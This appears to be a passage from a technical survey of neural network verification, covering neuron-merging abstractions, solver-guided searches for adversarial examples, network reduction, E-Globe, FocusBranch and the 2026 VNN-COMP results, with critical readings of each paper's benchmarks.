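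They tested the method on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, using Marabou, a complete verifier built around the simplex method, as the solver. They compared two starting points, one that merged every possible pair and one that stopped merging as soon as the abstraction gave a wrong answer on any of a set of sample inputs. Merging every possible pair was almost always faster, although they had expected the opposite because stopping early should lead to fewer refinements.

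The table compares Marabou with and without merging, under a limit of 20 hours per problem. The median times cover only the problems that both versions solved.

| Problems | Solved, Marabou alone | Solved, with merging | Median time, Marabou alone | Median time, with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 checks of the aircraft properties | 35 | 58 | 63,671 s | 1,045 s |
| 900 robustness checks, ε = 0.1 | 893 | 805 | 15.07 s | 0.026 s |

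On the robustness checks, merging was usually much faster than running Marabou alone, but it failed on 95 problems, compared with 7 for Marabou. Elboher and colleagues had chosen inputs where the network's top-ranked advice was far ahead of the second-best, so most of these problems probably had no adversarial example, and a coarse abstraction was often enough to prove it. The solver reached its answer on networks averaging 104 neurons, compared with 310 in the originals, counting inputs and outputs. For the aircraft properties, the average was 385, more than in the originals. The solver was still faster on these larger networks, perhaps because many of the original neurons remained merged.

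Repeated refinement can also take longer than verifying the original network directly. In *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022), Cohen, Elboher and colleagues reduced the number of refinements by changing the question as well as the network. In their example, the input x lies between 20 and 21, the network computes 34x, and the question is whether the output can exceed 800. It can't, because its maximum is 714. Merging the network's two neurons gives 70x, which ranges from 1,400 to 1,470, so the solver returns a false example. But the merged output is always at least 1,400 − 714 = 686 higher than the original output. The solver can therefore raise the threshold by 686, to 1,486, which the merged network never reaches.

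This works only if there is a guaranteed gap between the two outputs. In the two-input network around (0, 0), the merged network's rival score can be as low as zero, so the threshold can't rise.

Across the aircraft networks and three digit classifiers, Cohen and colleagues' version finished 2,674 checks, while the earlier merging method finished 1,618. On one of the digit classifiers, it finished fewer than the earlier method, 529 compared with 595. They did not compare it with Marabou alone. The largest network had only 320 hidden neurons, and the time limit for each check on a digit classifier was three days, so the results are not evidence that merging works on large networks.

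Branch and bound also refines step by step, but it starts from a loose relaxation instead of a merged network. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, call it the state-of-the-art approach to abstraction refinement. They observed that the bound usually rises with each split along a branch, so they split several neurons at once and then used binary search to find the depth at which the branch closes. This reduced average verification times by 17–30% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

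### Using the labels to search for an adversarial example

The labels also indicate how to change the input, even if no neurons merge. Chauhan, Afzal and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Finding Adversarial Examples with DNN Preprocessing*, whose co-authors include Elboher and Katz, turned them into a search method:

1. Label the rival class's output as increasing and the current class's output as decreasing, and carry the labels back to the inputs. Hidden neurons that push both ways split into copies as before, but inputs do not. An input that pushes both ways is called mixed.
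2. Move every increasing input to the top of its allowed range and every decreasing input to the bottom.
3. Use a solver to choose the mixed inputs. The query covers only the inputs and the first hidden layer. It maximises the sum of the increasing neurons minus the sum of the decreasing ones.
4. Run the resulting input through the whole network, and stop if the class has changed.
5. Otherwise, block this input and add soft constraints, which the solver may break if it can't satisfy them all. They ask for each increasing neuron to be at least as high as in the failed attempt, and each decreasing neuron to be at least as low. Then solve the query again.

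Raising an increasing input never reduces the rival's lead, whatever the values of the other inputs. So if an adversarial example exists, one still exists after the second step sets every labelled input to its limit. If no inputs were mixed, a single pass through the network would show whether there is one.

In the two-input network, x1 is increasing because it adds to both neurons, and x2 is mixed because it adds to one and subtracts from the other. At ε = 1.5, the method sets x1 to 1.5 and has the solver maximise z1 + z2. This sum equals 2x1, so it does not depend on x2. Every allowed x2 gives a rival score of 3 and a margin of −0.5, so the first attempt succeeds. The labels "increasing" and "mixed" depend only on the weights, so the flat region that can trap PGD does not affect them.

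At ε = 1, every choice of x2 gives a margin of 0.5, so every value the solver proposes fails. Blocking a failed value removes only one point from an infinite set, so the solver can keep proposing new values without ever producing a certificate.

### Two attempts on a four-input network

Chauhan and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with four inputs, one hidden layer of four neurons and two outputs. Each input may change by 0.5. The third input is increasing, so it rises from −0.7 to −0.2. The fourth is decreasing and falls from −1 to −1.5. The first two are mixed. In the hidden layer, the second and fourth neurons are increasing and the first and third are decreasing, so the solver maximises

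(n2 + n4) − (n1 + n3).

Here n1 to n4 are the neurons' values before the ReLU. The query in the first attempt contains no ReLU, so it is a linear problem and can be solved without splitting into cases.

| | Inputs | Current class | Rival class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6, −1.9, −0.7, −1 | 4.6 | −0.25 |
| First attempt | 0.1, −1.4, −0.2, −1.5 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Second attempt | 0.85, −1.4, −0.2, −1.5 | 1.1 | 1.75 |

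The first attempt sets each mixed input to an end of its range, which leaves the current class ahead by 0.1. The solver then blocks this input and adds four soft constraints: n1 ≤ 2.1, n2 ≥ 3.1, n3 ≤ −2.6 and n4 ≥ −0.3. In the second attempt it raises the first input by 0.75, and the rival class wins. The change raises n2 from 3.1 to 4.6, as intended, but also raises n1 from 2.1 to 2.85, which breaks a soft constraint.

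The first attempt already had the highest possible value of the objective, yet only the second changed the class. One reason is that n3 was −2.6, so its ReLU output was already zero. Lowering n3 further improves the objective without affecting the network's output.

The objective also doesn't account for the size of the weights in later layers. Suppose the rival's score in the two-input network were h1 + 10 · h2 instead of h1 + h2. The labels and the query would not change, so the objective would still not favour any value of x2. But with x1 at 1.5, the rival's score would be 3 at x2 = 1.5 and 30 at x2 = −1.5. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know a good objective, and suggest measuring how important each neuron is.

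### Tests on 186 aircraft problems

Chauhan and colleagues compared a prototype with the 2021 competition versions of Marabou and α,β-CROWN. The problems were the standard ACAS Xu properties, so a violation is often not an adversarial example in the narrow sense. All three programs ran on one processor core with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The prototype used the Z3 solver and made up to 80 attempts. The table shows the number of violations found and the total time.

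| Property | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | Prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0 in 64 s | 0 in 649 s | 0 in 84 s |
| 2 | 45 | 38 in 426 s | 35 in 1,489 s | 34 in 30 s |
| 3 | 45 | 3 in 93 s | 3 in 306 s | 3 in 83 s |
| 4 | 45 | 3 in 12 s | 3 in 95 s | 3 in 83 s |
| 5 to 10 | 6 | 0 in 578 s | 0 in 527 s | 0 in 12 s |
| All | 186 | 44 in 1,173 s | 41 in 3,067 s | 40 in 292 s |

Chauhan and colleagues conclude that the prototype was about 75% faster than α,β-CROWN and 90% faster than Marabou. These totals are not directly comparable. When the prototype finds no violation, it returns "unknown" after its last attempt, which took about two seconds per problem on average, whereas the other two programs use that time to look for a certificate.

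A fairer comparison uses only the 40 problems on which the prototype found a violation. On these, the prototype took 9.2 seconds in total, compared with 13.9 for α,β-CROWN and 799.7 for Marabou. Its advantage over α,β-CROWN falls to about a third less time, or roughly a tenth of a second per problem. This still favours the prototype, because it leaves out the violations that only the other programs found. Chauhan and colleagues did not include a gradient attack such as PGD, which would have been the closest equivalent to the prototype.

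The results therefore support only the claim that a query about the first layer can find most violations in these networks very quickly. The networks have only five inputs and 300 hidden neurons, so the solver had few values to choose. It is also unclear how much the labels contributed. An input has a single label only if every path from it to the output changes the output in the same direction. With six hidden layers of 50 neurons, about 15.6 billion paths lead from each input to each output, so probably all five inputs were mixed. Most first-layer neurons would then also have both increasing and decreasing copies with identical incoming weights, and these would partly or wholly cancel in a plain sum like the one in the example.

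In a larger network, the first-layer query would grow only with the number of inputs and first-layer neurons, however many layers follow. But each further layer also puts the objective further from the output it is meant to influence. Chauhan and colleagues propose gradually extending the query to deeper layers, which would gain accuracy but lose speed. Once the query covers every layer, the method becomes complete, but the solver has to solve the full problem again, with no speed advantage. The prototype used only the first layer, and they left tests on images, video and audio to future work.

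### Reductions tested on larger networks

Other researchers merged neurons according to how they behave instead of how they affect the output. *DeepAbstract* (2020) groups neurons that give similar values on a set of sample inputs, though two neurons that agree on every sample may still differ on another input within the budget. *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (2023) finds that grouping by values reproduces the original network much more accurately on typical inputs than grouping by weights, but makes the error harder to analyse.

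Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, report that *DeepAbstract* has to keep 80–90% of the neurons to guarantee a limit on the error. They compute each neuron's output range for the whole box instead of using samples, and merge neurons with similar, narrow ranges. For example, if a hundred neurons all output between 0.99 and 1, the method can replace them with constants and pass a small interval of possible error to the next layer. Their program starts with a very small network and enlarges it if the proof fails.

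This works well on images because neighbouring pixels often have similar values. On one convolutional digit classifier, it reduced the 784 inputs to 28 on average and the total time from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds. The paper also applies it to a CIFAR-10 network with up to 32,768 neurons in a layer, at budgets of 0.01 and 0.001. The gain was smaller on an ACAS Xu problem, where 61% of the neurons remained and the time fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds. The paper notes that another method had reduced the ACAS Xu networks to ten neurons in total, but its output ranges, as wide as 10¹⁷, were too wide to certify anything useful.

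Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023), in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, shrink the network without changing its output within the budget, so the reduction never produces a false example. They remove only stable neurons, which are either always off or always on within the budget. They delete the neurons that are always off. Those that are always on are linear, so a large group of them can be replaced by as many neurons as there are in the next layer. They work backwards from the last hidden layer because the output layer is small and each reduced layer limits the size of the one before it.

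They tested this on 12 networks with up to 286,820 ReLUs, using only problems without a known counterexample. The table shows four of these networks, including the largest, which sorts small photographs into 100 classes. Times are averages over the problems that α,β-CROWN solved both with and without the reduction.

| Network | ReLUs | ReLUs after reduction | α,β-CROWN, original | α,β-CROWN, reduced |
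|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,536 | 992 | 100.5 s | 89.8 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 6,244 | 567 | 13.5 s | 11.8 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, larger | 62,464 | 6,495 | 26.9 s | 20.0 s |
| 100 classes, residual | 286,820 | 7,207 | 14.3 s | 5.7 s |

On average the networks became about ten times smaller, but α,β-CROWN became only 1.5 times faster and solved 11 more of the 359 problems. The second network lost more than 90% of its ReLUs, but the time fell by only 13%. Removing stable neurons makes each case faster to bound, but the unstable neurons remain and still require splits.

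## Solvers aimed at finding an example, 2021 to 2026

A solver that only has to find an adversarial example can stop at the first input with a negative margin. Since 2021, several groups have written solvers that still treat the network as a set of constraints but use them mainly to guide the search for such an input. Some of these solvers prove nothing when they find no such input, while others run alongside a method that can produce certificates.

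### A ReLU without a binary variable

A MILP solver uses a binary variable to record whether each neuron is on or off. Two non-negative numbers can do the same job. If z is the neuron's input, the solver writes

z = p − q, with p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0 and p · q = 0,

and takes p as the neuron's output. The product is zero only if at least one of the two numbers is zero. An input of 3 therefore requires p = 3 and q = 0, and an input of −2 requires p = 0 and q = 2. Without the condition on the product, p = 5 and q = 7 would also give −2, and the neuron would wrongly output 5. Optimisation researchers call this a complementarity constraint. Fischetti and Jo's MILP encoding used the same two numbers, with a binary variable in place of the condition on the product.

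The encoding is exact, and it doesn't need the bounds l and u, which weaken a MILP when they are too loose. However, it isn't convex. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both meet the condition, but their midpoint (½, ½) doesn't, because its product is ¼ rather than 0. A standard nonlinear solver therefore finds a local optimum, which may not be the best solution overall.

Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer (2021), in *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates*, add up the products for all neurons and require the total to be at most zero. No product can be negative, so this single inequality forces every product to zero. They preferred it to a separate inequality for each layer because the solver converged better.

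### The whole network as one function

Yang and colleagues also tried leaving the network out of the constraints altogether, which they call the embedded formulation. The solver instead calls the network as a function, using existing machine-learning software to compute its outputs and their derivatives.

The embedded problem has the same number of variables however large the network is, because the solver calls the network as a function and has no variables for the hidden neurons. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs, ten outputs and 200 ReLUs, it has 794 variables. The complementarity version adds two for each ReLU, for a total of 1,194. With 10,000 ReLUs, the embedded problem would still have 794 variables, while the complementarity version would have 20,794. In the embedded problem, a larger network only makes each function call take longer, as in a gradient attack.

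Nonlinear solvers can have difficulty detecting when to stop on a ReLU network. They usually rely on the slope shrinking towards zero near an optimum, but a ReLU network has kinks, where the slope changes abruptly. For example, max(0, x) + max(0, −x) has its minimum at x = 0, but its slope is −1 on one side and +1 on the other, however close x gets. Yang and colleagues tested Ipopt, an open-source nonlinear solver, on an engine design problem with an embedded ReLU network. Ipopt was still jumping between similar values after 3,000 iterations, but it converged in 25 when they used a network with a smooth activation function instead. Changing the activation function is little help when testing an existing ReLU network, because the new network may have different adversarial examples.

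Yang and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the embedded and complementarity versions have the same stationary points. The complementarity version therefore doesn't remove the flat region of the two-input network. Its practical advantage is that the solver handles only smooth functions.

### CPLEX and Ipopt on digit classifiers

To compare the formulations, Yang and colleagues trained ten MNIST classifiers with one or two hidden layers of 20 to 100 neurons per layer, all 96–98% accurate. For 100 digits per network, they searched for the closest image in the ℓ2 norm that the network would classify as a zero, with a probability at least 1.2 times that of any other digit. CPLEX solved the MILP version and Ipopt the other two. Every search started from an image the network already classified as a zero. Each search had a limit of one hour on one processor thread, and Ipopt also had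 a limit of 3,000 iterations.

The table shows seven of the ten networks. The objective measures how much the image changed, so lower is better. It is probably the squared distance, because one average is 54.83 and the ℓ2 distance between two MNIST images can't exceed 28. "Found" is the number of searches that improved on the starting image, and the embedded objective is an average over those searches only.

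| Hidden layers | CPLEX: proved closest | CPLEX: time | CPLEX: objective | Complementarity: time | Complementarity: objective | Embedded: found | Embedded: objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 1.8 s | 1.79 | 0.3 s | 1.80 | 88 | 1.80 |
| 60 | 52 | 2,302 s | 1.85 | 4.8 s | 1.87 | 100 | 1.91 |
| 100 | 16 | 3,078 s | 2.16 | 22.9 s | 2.18 | 92 | 2.09 |
| 20, 20 | 100 | 106 s | 1.20 | 0.8 s | 1.22 | 100 | 4.04 |
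| 40, 40 | 16 | 3,100 s | 1.90 | 4.4 s | 1.77 | 84 | 1.68 |
| 60, 60 | 5 | 3,513 s | 6.85 | 14.3 s | 1.88 | 100 | 12.61 |
| 100, 100 | 0 | 3,600 s | 54.83 | 57.0 s | 1.78 | 100 | 1.83 |

On the networks with one hidden layer, CPLEX usually found an image that was 1–2% closer. On the largest network, CPLEX failed to improve on the starting image in 58 of 100 searches, while Ipopt with complementarity constraints improved on it every time, in about a minute. Across the three largest networks, CPLEX found the best image in 13 of 300 cases.

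The complementarity version still slows down as networks grow. On networks with two hidden layers, searches took about 70 times as long when there were five times as many neurons. The embedded version's average time stayed between 27 and 48 seconds on all ten networks, with no clear trend. However, it failed in about 5% of searches, and on some networks the images it found were much further from the originals.

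Depth can also greatly affect solving time. In another test, Yang and colleagues used ten small networks to model the flow in a set of oil wells. The networks had 520 ReLUs in total, arranged in either two hidden layers per network or four to five. With all other yes-or-no decisions fixed, CPLEX took between 15 and 169 seconds on the shallow networks. On the deep ones, it found no solution within an hour in any of ten attempts. Ipopt with complementarity constraints took about two seconds or less on both.

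Neither Ipopt version can produce a certificate or prove that no closer example exists. CPLEX can do both, but only if it finishes.

### Moving between linear regions

Within one linear region, a linear program finds the best input exactly, as Bastani and colleagues showed in 2016. A local search can extend this by repeatedly moving to a neighbouring region. The 2024 method by Tong and colleagues works this way and needs no search tree.

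An earlier search by Perakis and Tsiourvas considers several regions at once. It fixes every neuron that is clearly on or off at the current point and lets the solver choose the state of any neuron whose input is exactly zero. The resulting small MILP covers every region touching the current point. In the two-input network, all four regions meet at (0, 0), so the first step from there would solve the whole problem. In a larger network, each step finds a result at least as good as a single linear program would, but takes longer.

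Tong and colleagues compared their search with the MILP-based search on networks with random weights, giving each an hour to find the highest output it could. On networks with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 500 neurons, their search reached a local optimum and restarted about 25 times on average, while the MILP-based search completed one run. Across all network sizes, their search's result was at least 1% better in 64% of cases and at least 1% worse in 12%.

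Each search can get stuck, so it needs a good starting point. From (−0.5, 0) in the two-input network, the linear program finds no better input in the flat region, and the search stops. After each search, Tong and colleagues therefore force one more neuron to switch state and solve the relaxation again, which gives a starting point in a different region. They are more likely to pick a neuron if the relaxation's solution conflicts with its current state.

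Even a linear program becomes slow when the network has tens of thousands of neurons. In December 2025, Tong and colleagues replaced it with gradient steps. Their search resembles PGD but keeps the best input found so far. When progress stalls, it restarts from a random point near that input instead of anywhere in the box.

A second version also uses the linear regions to set the length of each step. Suppose one neuron's input is 0.3 and falls by 0.1 for each unit of movement along the gradient, so the neuron switches off after three units. Another neuron's input is −0.5 and rises by 0.25 per unit, so that neuron switches on after two. If no other neuron switches sooner, the current region ends after two units. The search lengthens any step that is too short compared with this distance. This matters in deep networks with small weights, where the gradient can become so small that ordinary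 steps barely move the network's input.

Tong and colleagues tested these searches for two hours each on networks with 10 to 1,000 inputs and two to eight hidden layers of 100 to 10,000 neurons. The largest had 80,000 ReLUs and about 710 million weights. The version that adjusts its steps did best on deeper networks and those with more inputs, while the linear-program search did best on some of the smallest. The comparison excludes tuning time. For each network size, the researchers tried 45 combinations of settings on five networks for five minutes each, a total of almost 19 hours per algorithm.

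These results concern networks with random weights, and the 2025 tests did not include adversarial examples. They also only rank the searches against one another, so they don't show how close any of them came to the true maximum. As with PGD, failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists.

### An attack that shortens the exact search

A quick attack can also make an exact solver faster. *Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses PGD to find a rough adversarial example before setting up the MILP. The nearest adversarial example can't be further away than the one PGD found, so the limits on the neurons' values only need to hold within that distance.

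In the two-input network, one PGD step from (0.5, 0.2) led to (1.3, 0.2), an adversarial example at an ℓ∞ distance of 1.3. Within that distance, z1 and z2 stay between −2.6 and 2.6, compared with −10 and 10 for all inputs from −5 to 5.

Zhu and colleagues compared their program, Agrify, with the solver by Tjeng and colleagues and with Venus, another complete verifier. They used the first 100 MNIST test images and an ℓ∞ budget of 15/255. The table gives the total time for each network.

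| ReLUs | Agrify | Solver by Tjeng and colleagues | Venus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 203 s | 1,452 s | 50 s |
| 60 | 566 s | 2,262 s | 67 s |
| 1,024 | 24,731 s | 69,054 s | 5,032 s |
| 500, trained for robustness | 1,028 s | 36,495 s | 36,377 s |

Agrify was 3 to 36 times faster than the solver by Tjeng and colleagues, which also looks for the closest adversarial example. Venus was faster than Agrify on the first three of the four networks, although Zhu and colleagues describe Agrify's performance as superior on all four. Venus only has to decide whether an example exists within the budget, which is easier. Some of Venus's adversarial examples were false, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to rounding errors.

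If a MILP has no solution, then no adversarial example meets its constraints, but one may exist outside them. By default, Agrify looks only for examples in the class with the second-highest score on the original image. If it finds none, the image may still have an adversarial example in one of the other eight classes.

### Trying the likeliest class first

A solver can treat each rival class as a separate problem, and the order in which it tries them affects how soon it finds an adversarial example. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels*, had already used target classes to guide a verifier. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, estimate how likely each rival class is to yield an adversarial example and start with the most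 likely.

Suppose the image shows a 4 and the only adversarial examples are read as a 9. A solver that tries 9 first can stop after one problem, whereas one that goes through the digits in order has to rule out eight other classes first. If no adversarial example exists, the order saves no work, because the solver has to rule out all nine classes. The order also doesn't change what a failed search proves. If the underlying solver has ruled out every class, the result is a certificate that no adversarial example exists.

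Guo and colleagues added the method to four existing verifiers and reported speed-ups of up to 218 times. If nine problems were equally hard, solving them in a better order could make the search at most nine times faster. The largest speed-ups therefore probably come from images where the solver can find an example quickly for one class but the other classes are very hard to rule out.

### Branch and bound as an attack

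In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (2022), Zhang, Wang and colleagues used branch and bound to search for adversarial examples on inputs where attacks such as PGD fail.

The two-input network shows why splitting can help. At ε = 1.5, PGD can't leave the region where both neurons are off, because the margin is flat there. If the solver splits on the first neuron and considers the case where it is on, it excludes the flat region, and the margin slopes downwards everywhere in the region that remains. Lower bounds from a relaxation can then show which cases are worth searching.

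In *E-Globe*, Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) group this method with PGD as a heuristic attack, so a failed search does not certify that the network is robust. Their solver, published in February 2026, searches for an example and a certificate at the same time.

### E-Globe: closing in on the smallest margin

E-Globe keeps two bounds on the smallest margin within the perturbation budget. The margin at any allowed input is an upper bound, so E-Globe uses Ipopt and complementarity constraints to find an input with a low margin. For the lower bound, it uses β-CROWN, the relaxation method that includes split decisions.

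The search can end in three ways:

- If the upper bound is negative, the input that produced it is an adversarial example.
- If the lower bound is positive, E-Globe has a certificate.
- If the two bounds are closer together than a tolerance chosen by the user, E-Globe returns both of them.

In the two-input network at ε = 1, a nonlinear solve that reaches (1, 0) gives an upper bound of 0.5, which is the exact minimum. The lower bound starts at −0.5, so E-Globe still has to split to certify robustness. At ε = 1.5, a nonlinear solve that reaches (1.5, 0) finds a margin of −0.5, so E-Globe can stop without splitting.

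E-Globe adds complementarity constraints only for unstable neurons. For numerical reasons, it allows the product in each constraint to exceed zero by at most 0.00001. Li and colleagues found that this had a negligible effect on the upper bound. Running the network on the resulting input gives the exact margin.

They also partly explain why a local solver does so well. If every unstable neuron is clearly on or off at the solution, and a standard technical condition holds, no other input in the same linear region has a lower margin, though an input in another region might. The solution is then as good as the one a linear program would find for that region, but the nonlinear solver also finds the region. In tests on 100 CIFAR-10 images, the number of neurons with neither p nor q clearly above zero was usually below five and never above ten.

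### Warm starts and the choice of splits

Splitting on a neuron sets q to zero if the neuron is on and p to zero if it is off. This removes one product constraint and leaves the rest of the nonlinear problem unchanged, so E-Globe starts Ipopt from the previous solution and updates only the affected part of its equations. Li and colleagues show times over five rounds of splitting for only one case, in which this made each solve two to five times faster.

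A nonlinear solve still takes much longer than computing a relaxation bound. Li and colleagues recommend spending as much time on relaxation bounds as one nonlinear solve takes before running Ipopt again.

E-Globe also uses the nonlinear solution to choose where to split. It adds a small bonus to the score from filtered smart branching for cases whose on and off states match those at the best input found, on the reasoning that the true minimum probably lies nearby. On one difficult image, the lower bound rose faster with this bonus, but the difference became clear only after about 200 rounds.

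### E-Globe's results against PGD and MILP

Li and colleagues tested small fully connected networks. Their MNIST classifier had two hidden layers of 50 neurons each, and their CIFAR-10 classifier had two hidden layers of 256. The CIFAR-10 network labelled only 57% of images correctly.

On ten MNIST images at ε = 0.1, the nonlinear solver took 1.4 seconds on average and came within 0.43 of the exact smallest margin, a relative error of about 4%. The MILP solver took 161 seconds on average to find that exact value. At ε = 0.01, the nonlinear solver's average error was 0.0004. The lower bound from α-CROWN without splits was 35.5 below the exact value at ε = 0.1 and 0.47 below it at ε = 0.01.

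The comparison with PGD used 100 CIFAR-10 images. "Bound obtained" is the share of images for which Li and colleagues count an upper bound, and the error is the average distance from the exact smallest margin.

| Budget | PGD: bound obtained | PGD: error | E-Globe: bound obtained | E-Globe: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21% | 0.17 | 100% | 0.0005 |
| 0.03 | 42% | 0.204 | 100% | 0.003 |

The shares make PGD look worse than it is. Li and colleagues count no bound for PGD when it finds no adversarial example, but every input that PGD tries gives a valid upper bound. E-Globe's 100% also doesn't mean that it found 100 adversarial examples. The errors are better evidence than the shares that the nonlinear solver gets closer to the minimum. However, PGD took only 0.002 seconds per image, so it could have made thousands more attempts in the time a typical nonlinear solve takes. The comparison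 doesn't show which method would find more adversarial examples in equal time.

The nonlinear solver's advantage over MILP depended on the number of unstable neurons. The nonlinear solver finished within 30 seconds when there were fewer than about 180. The MILP solver was sometimes faster when there were few unstable neurons, but above about 120 it was typically a hundred times slower, and many of its runs reached the limit of 2,500 seconds.

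Li and colleagues report that the full E-Globe method, with splitting and lower bounds, was two to three orders of magnitude faster than MILP on one difficult image, which took the MILP solver more than 2,000 seconds. The speed-up grew as they relaxed the tolerance from 0.01 to 1. With a loose tolerance, however, the method can stop before determining whether an adversarial example exists. For example, bounds of −0.3 and 0.5 are close enough to meet a tolerance of 1, but the image may or may not have an adversarial example. Li and colleagues therefore classify E-Globe as formally incomplete.

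### Choosing which pixels to change

The budgets in all the methods above limit the size of the change. An ℓ0 budget instead limits how many pixels may change, and each of those can take any valid value, so the solver must choose both the pixels and their values. For a budget of five pixels in an MNIST image, there are about 2.4 trillion possible sets of pixels, and each set leaves a separate problem with its own activation patterns. A MILP could encode the choice with one binary variable per pixel, which would add 784 binary variables to those for the ReLUs.

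*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) applies branch and bound to the choice of pixels. Each case in the search tree consists of a set of pixels and a number called the level. With a budget of five pixels and a level of two, at most three of the changed pixels may lie outside the set, so if all five change, at least two must be inside it.

FocusBranch first tries to certify a case with a linear relaxation. The relaxation gives a linear function of the pixels, so the worst choice of pixels is easy to find. Suppose two pixels may change, and four pixels can lower the bound on the margin by 5, 4, 3 and 1. If the two pixels can be chosen freely, the bound can fall by at most 5 + 4 = 9. If one change is reserved for the third pixel, it can fall by at most 5 + 3 = 8. A bound that starts at 8.5 is therefore sure to stay above zero, which certifies the case, only when that change is reserved.

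If the bound is not positive, FocusBranch splits the case. When the set contains exactly as many pixels as the level, FocusBranch creates a new case for each further pixel that could be added. When the set is larger, FocusBranch divides it into smaller, overlapping sets. For example, if two of the pixels 1, 2, 3 and 4 must change, the sets {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 4} cover all six possible pairs.

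Certifying a case near the top of the tree can save a lot of work. If FocusBranch certifies all changes that involve one particular pixel, it rules out about 15.5 billion of the sets of five pixels at once. The bounds for such broad cases may be too loose, so it doesn't always start with them. It tests samples at different levels, estimates how many it could certify and how long each would take, and chooses the plan with the lowest predicted time.

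FocusBranch calls a MILP solver to look for an adversarial example only when all five pixels are fixed and the bound is still not positive. It is therefore mainly a certification method, although it returns an example if the solver finds one. If it closes every case without finding one, none exists, provided the MILP solver is reliable.

Deng and colleagues tested 13 classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. With up to five pixels changed, FocusBranch certified 87.2% of the candidate problems on fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average, and 85.9% on convolutional networks, in 151 seconds. The strongest earlier verifier, which always requires the changed pixels to lie inside one set, certified 42.5% and 61.4% respectively.

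## What the yearly solver competition shows about size, 2020 to 2026

Most published comparisons between solvers come from the developers of one of them. VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, runs programs from many teams on the same problems. It has taken place every year since 2020 and, according to the organisers' website, originated in a 2019 workshop.

### How the competition works

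Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The program must find an input that violates the property or prove that none exists. Many properties concern adversarial examples, and others concern power grids, aircraft or control systems. Related instances form a benchmark. Under the rules, the time limits in a benchmark should total at most six hours, which allows six instances of an hour each or a hundred of 3.6 minutes each.

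A correct answer earns 10 points regardless of speed, a timeout earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150. In 2026, NeuralSAT solved 963 of 1,080 instances on one benchmark but scored zero because of 86 penalties. The organisers rescale the points so that the best program on each benchmark gets 100, whether the benchmark has 12 instances or 1,080.

If one program reports an adversarial example and another reports a certificate that none exists, the first must supply the input. The organisers run the network on that input and accept the example if it violates the property. They have no comparable check for certificates.

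Teams choose between cloud machines of equal cost, with or without a graphics processor. In 2024, four of the eight listed teams chose a machine without a graphics processor, according to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024). Three of seven did so in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026, three of thirteen did.

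### The 2026 results

The 2026 regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. The table shows five of the thirteen programs. "Examples" includes all inputs that violate a property, including those that are not adversarial in the narrow sense.

| Program | Examples | Certificates | Total solved | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,161 | 1,947 | 3,108 | 0 |
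| PyRAT | 1,093 | 1,586 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 998 | 1,639 | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 | 1,551 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN, which combines fast bounds with splitting on a graphics processor, solved 94% of the instances. It had also won in 2024 and 2025. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines established techniques, including bound propagation, adjustable slopes and MILP, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its developers describe as "maybe new".

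Almost a third of the instances come from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. Both leading programs solved all 1,080 of its instances. α,β-CROWN solved 91% of the instances in the other 23 benchmarks.

### What a simple program can solve

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry by Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers. It runs PGD to look for an example and then tries to certify the property with CROWN and α-CROWN. It never splits a problem into cases, and it ran on the machine without a graphics processor. It found 85% as many examples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many certificates.

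These totals need some adjustment. The results list SuperSimple on only 16 of the 24 benchmarks, and safeNLP alone supplied 662 of its examples.

| Benchmarks compared | Examples, SuperSimple | Examples, α,β-CROWN | Certificates, SuperSimple | Certificates, α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 1,007 | 1,087 | 544 | 1,607 |
| Without safeNLP | 345 | 425 | 383 | 1,189 |

The difference between examples and certificates remains after both adjustments. SuperSimple's 14 incorrect answers were all on SAT ReLU, a benchmark built from 3-SAT formulas with known answers. They left it with no points on that benchmark but are too few to affect the comparison.

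The choice of instances has a larger effect. On two image benchmarks, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, SuperSimple produced no certificates, while α,β-CROWN produced 266. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed both benchmarks and removed the images that plain CROWN could certify. Other benchmarks are designed to defeat simple attacks. A power-grid benchmark uses budgets at which a basic PGD attack failed, and SoundnessBench contains planted examples that are hard for PGD to find. SuperSimple found no examples on these two, while α,β-CROWN found 51. Without these four benchmarks and safeNLP, SuperSimple found 277 examples and produced 355 certificates, while α,β-CROWN found 303 and produced 847.

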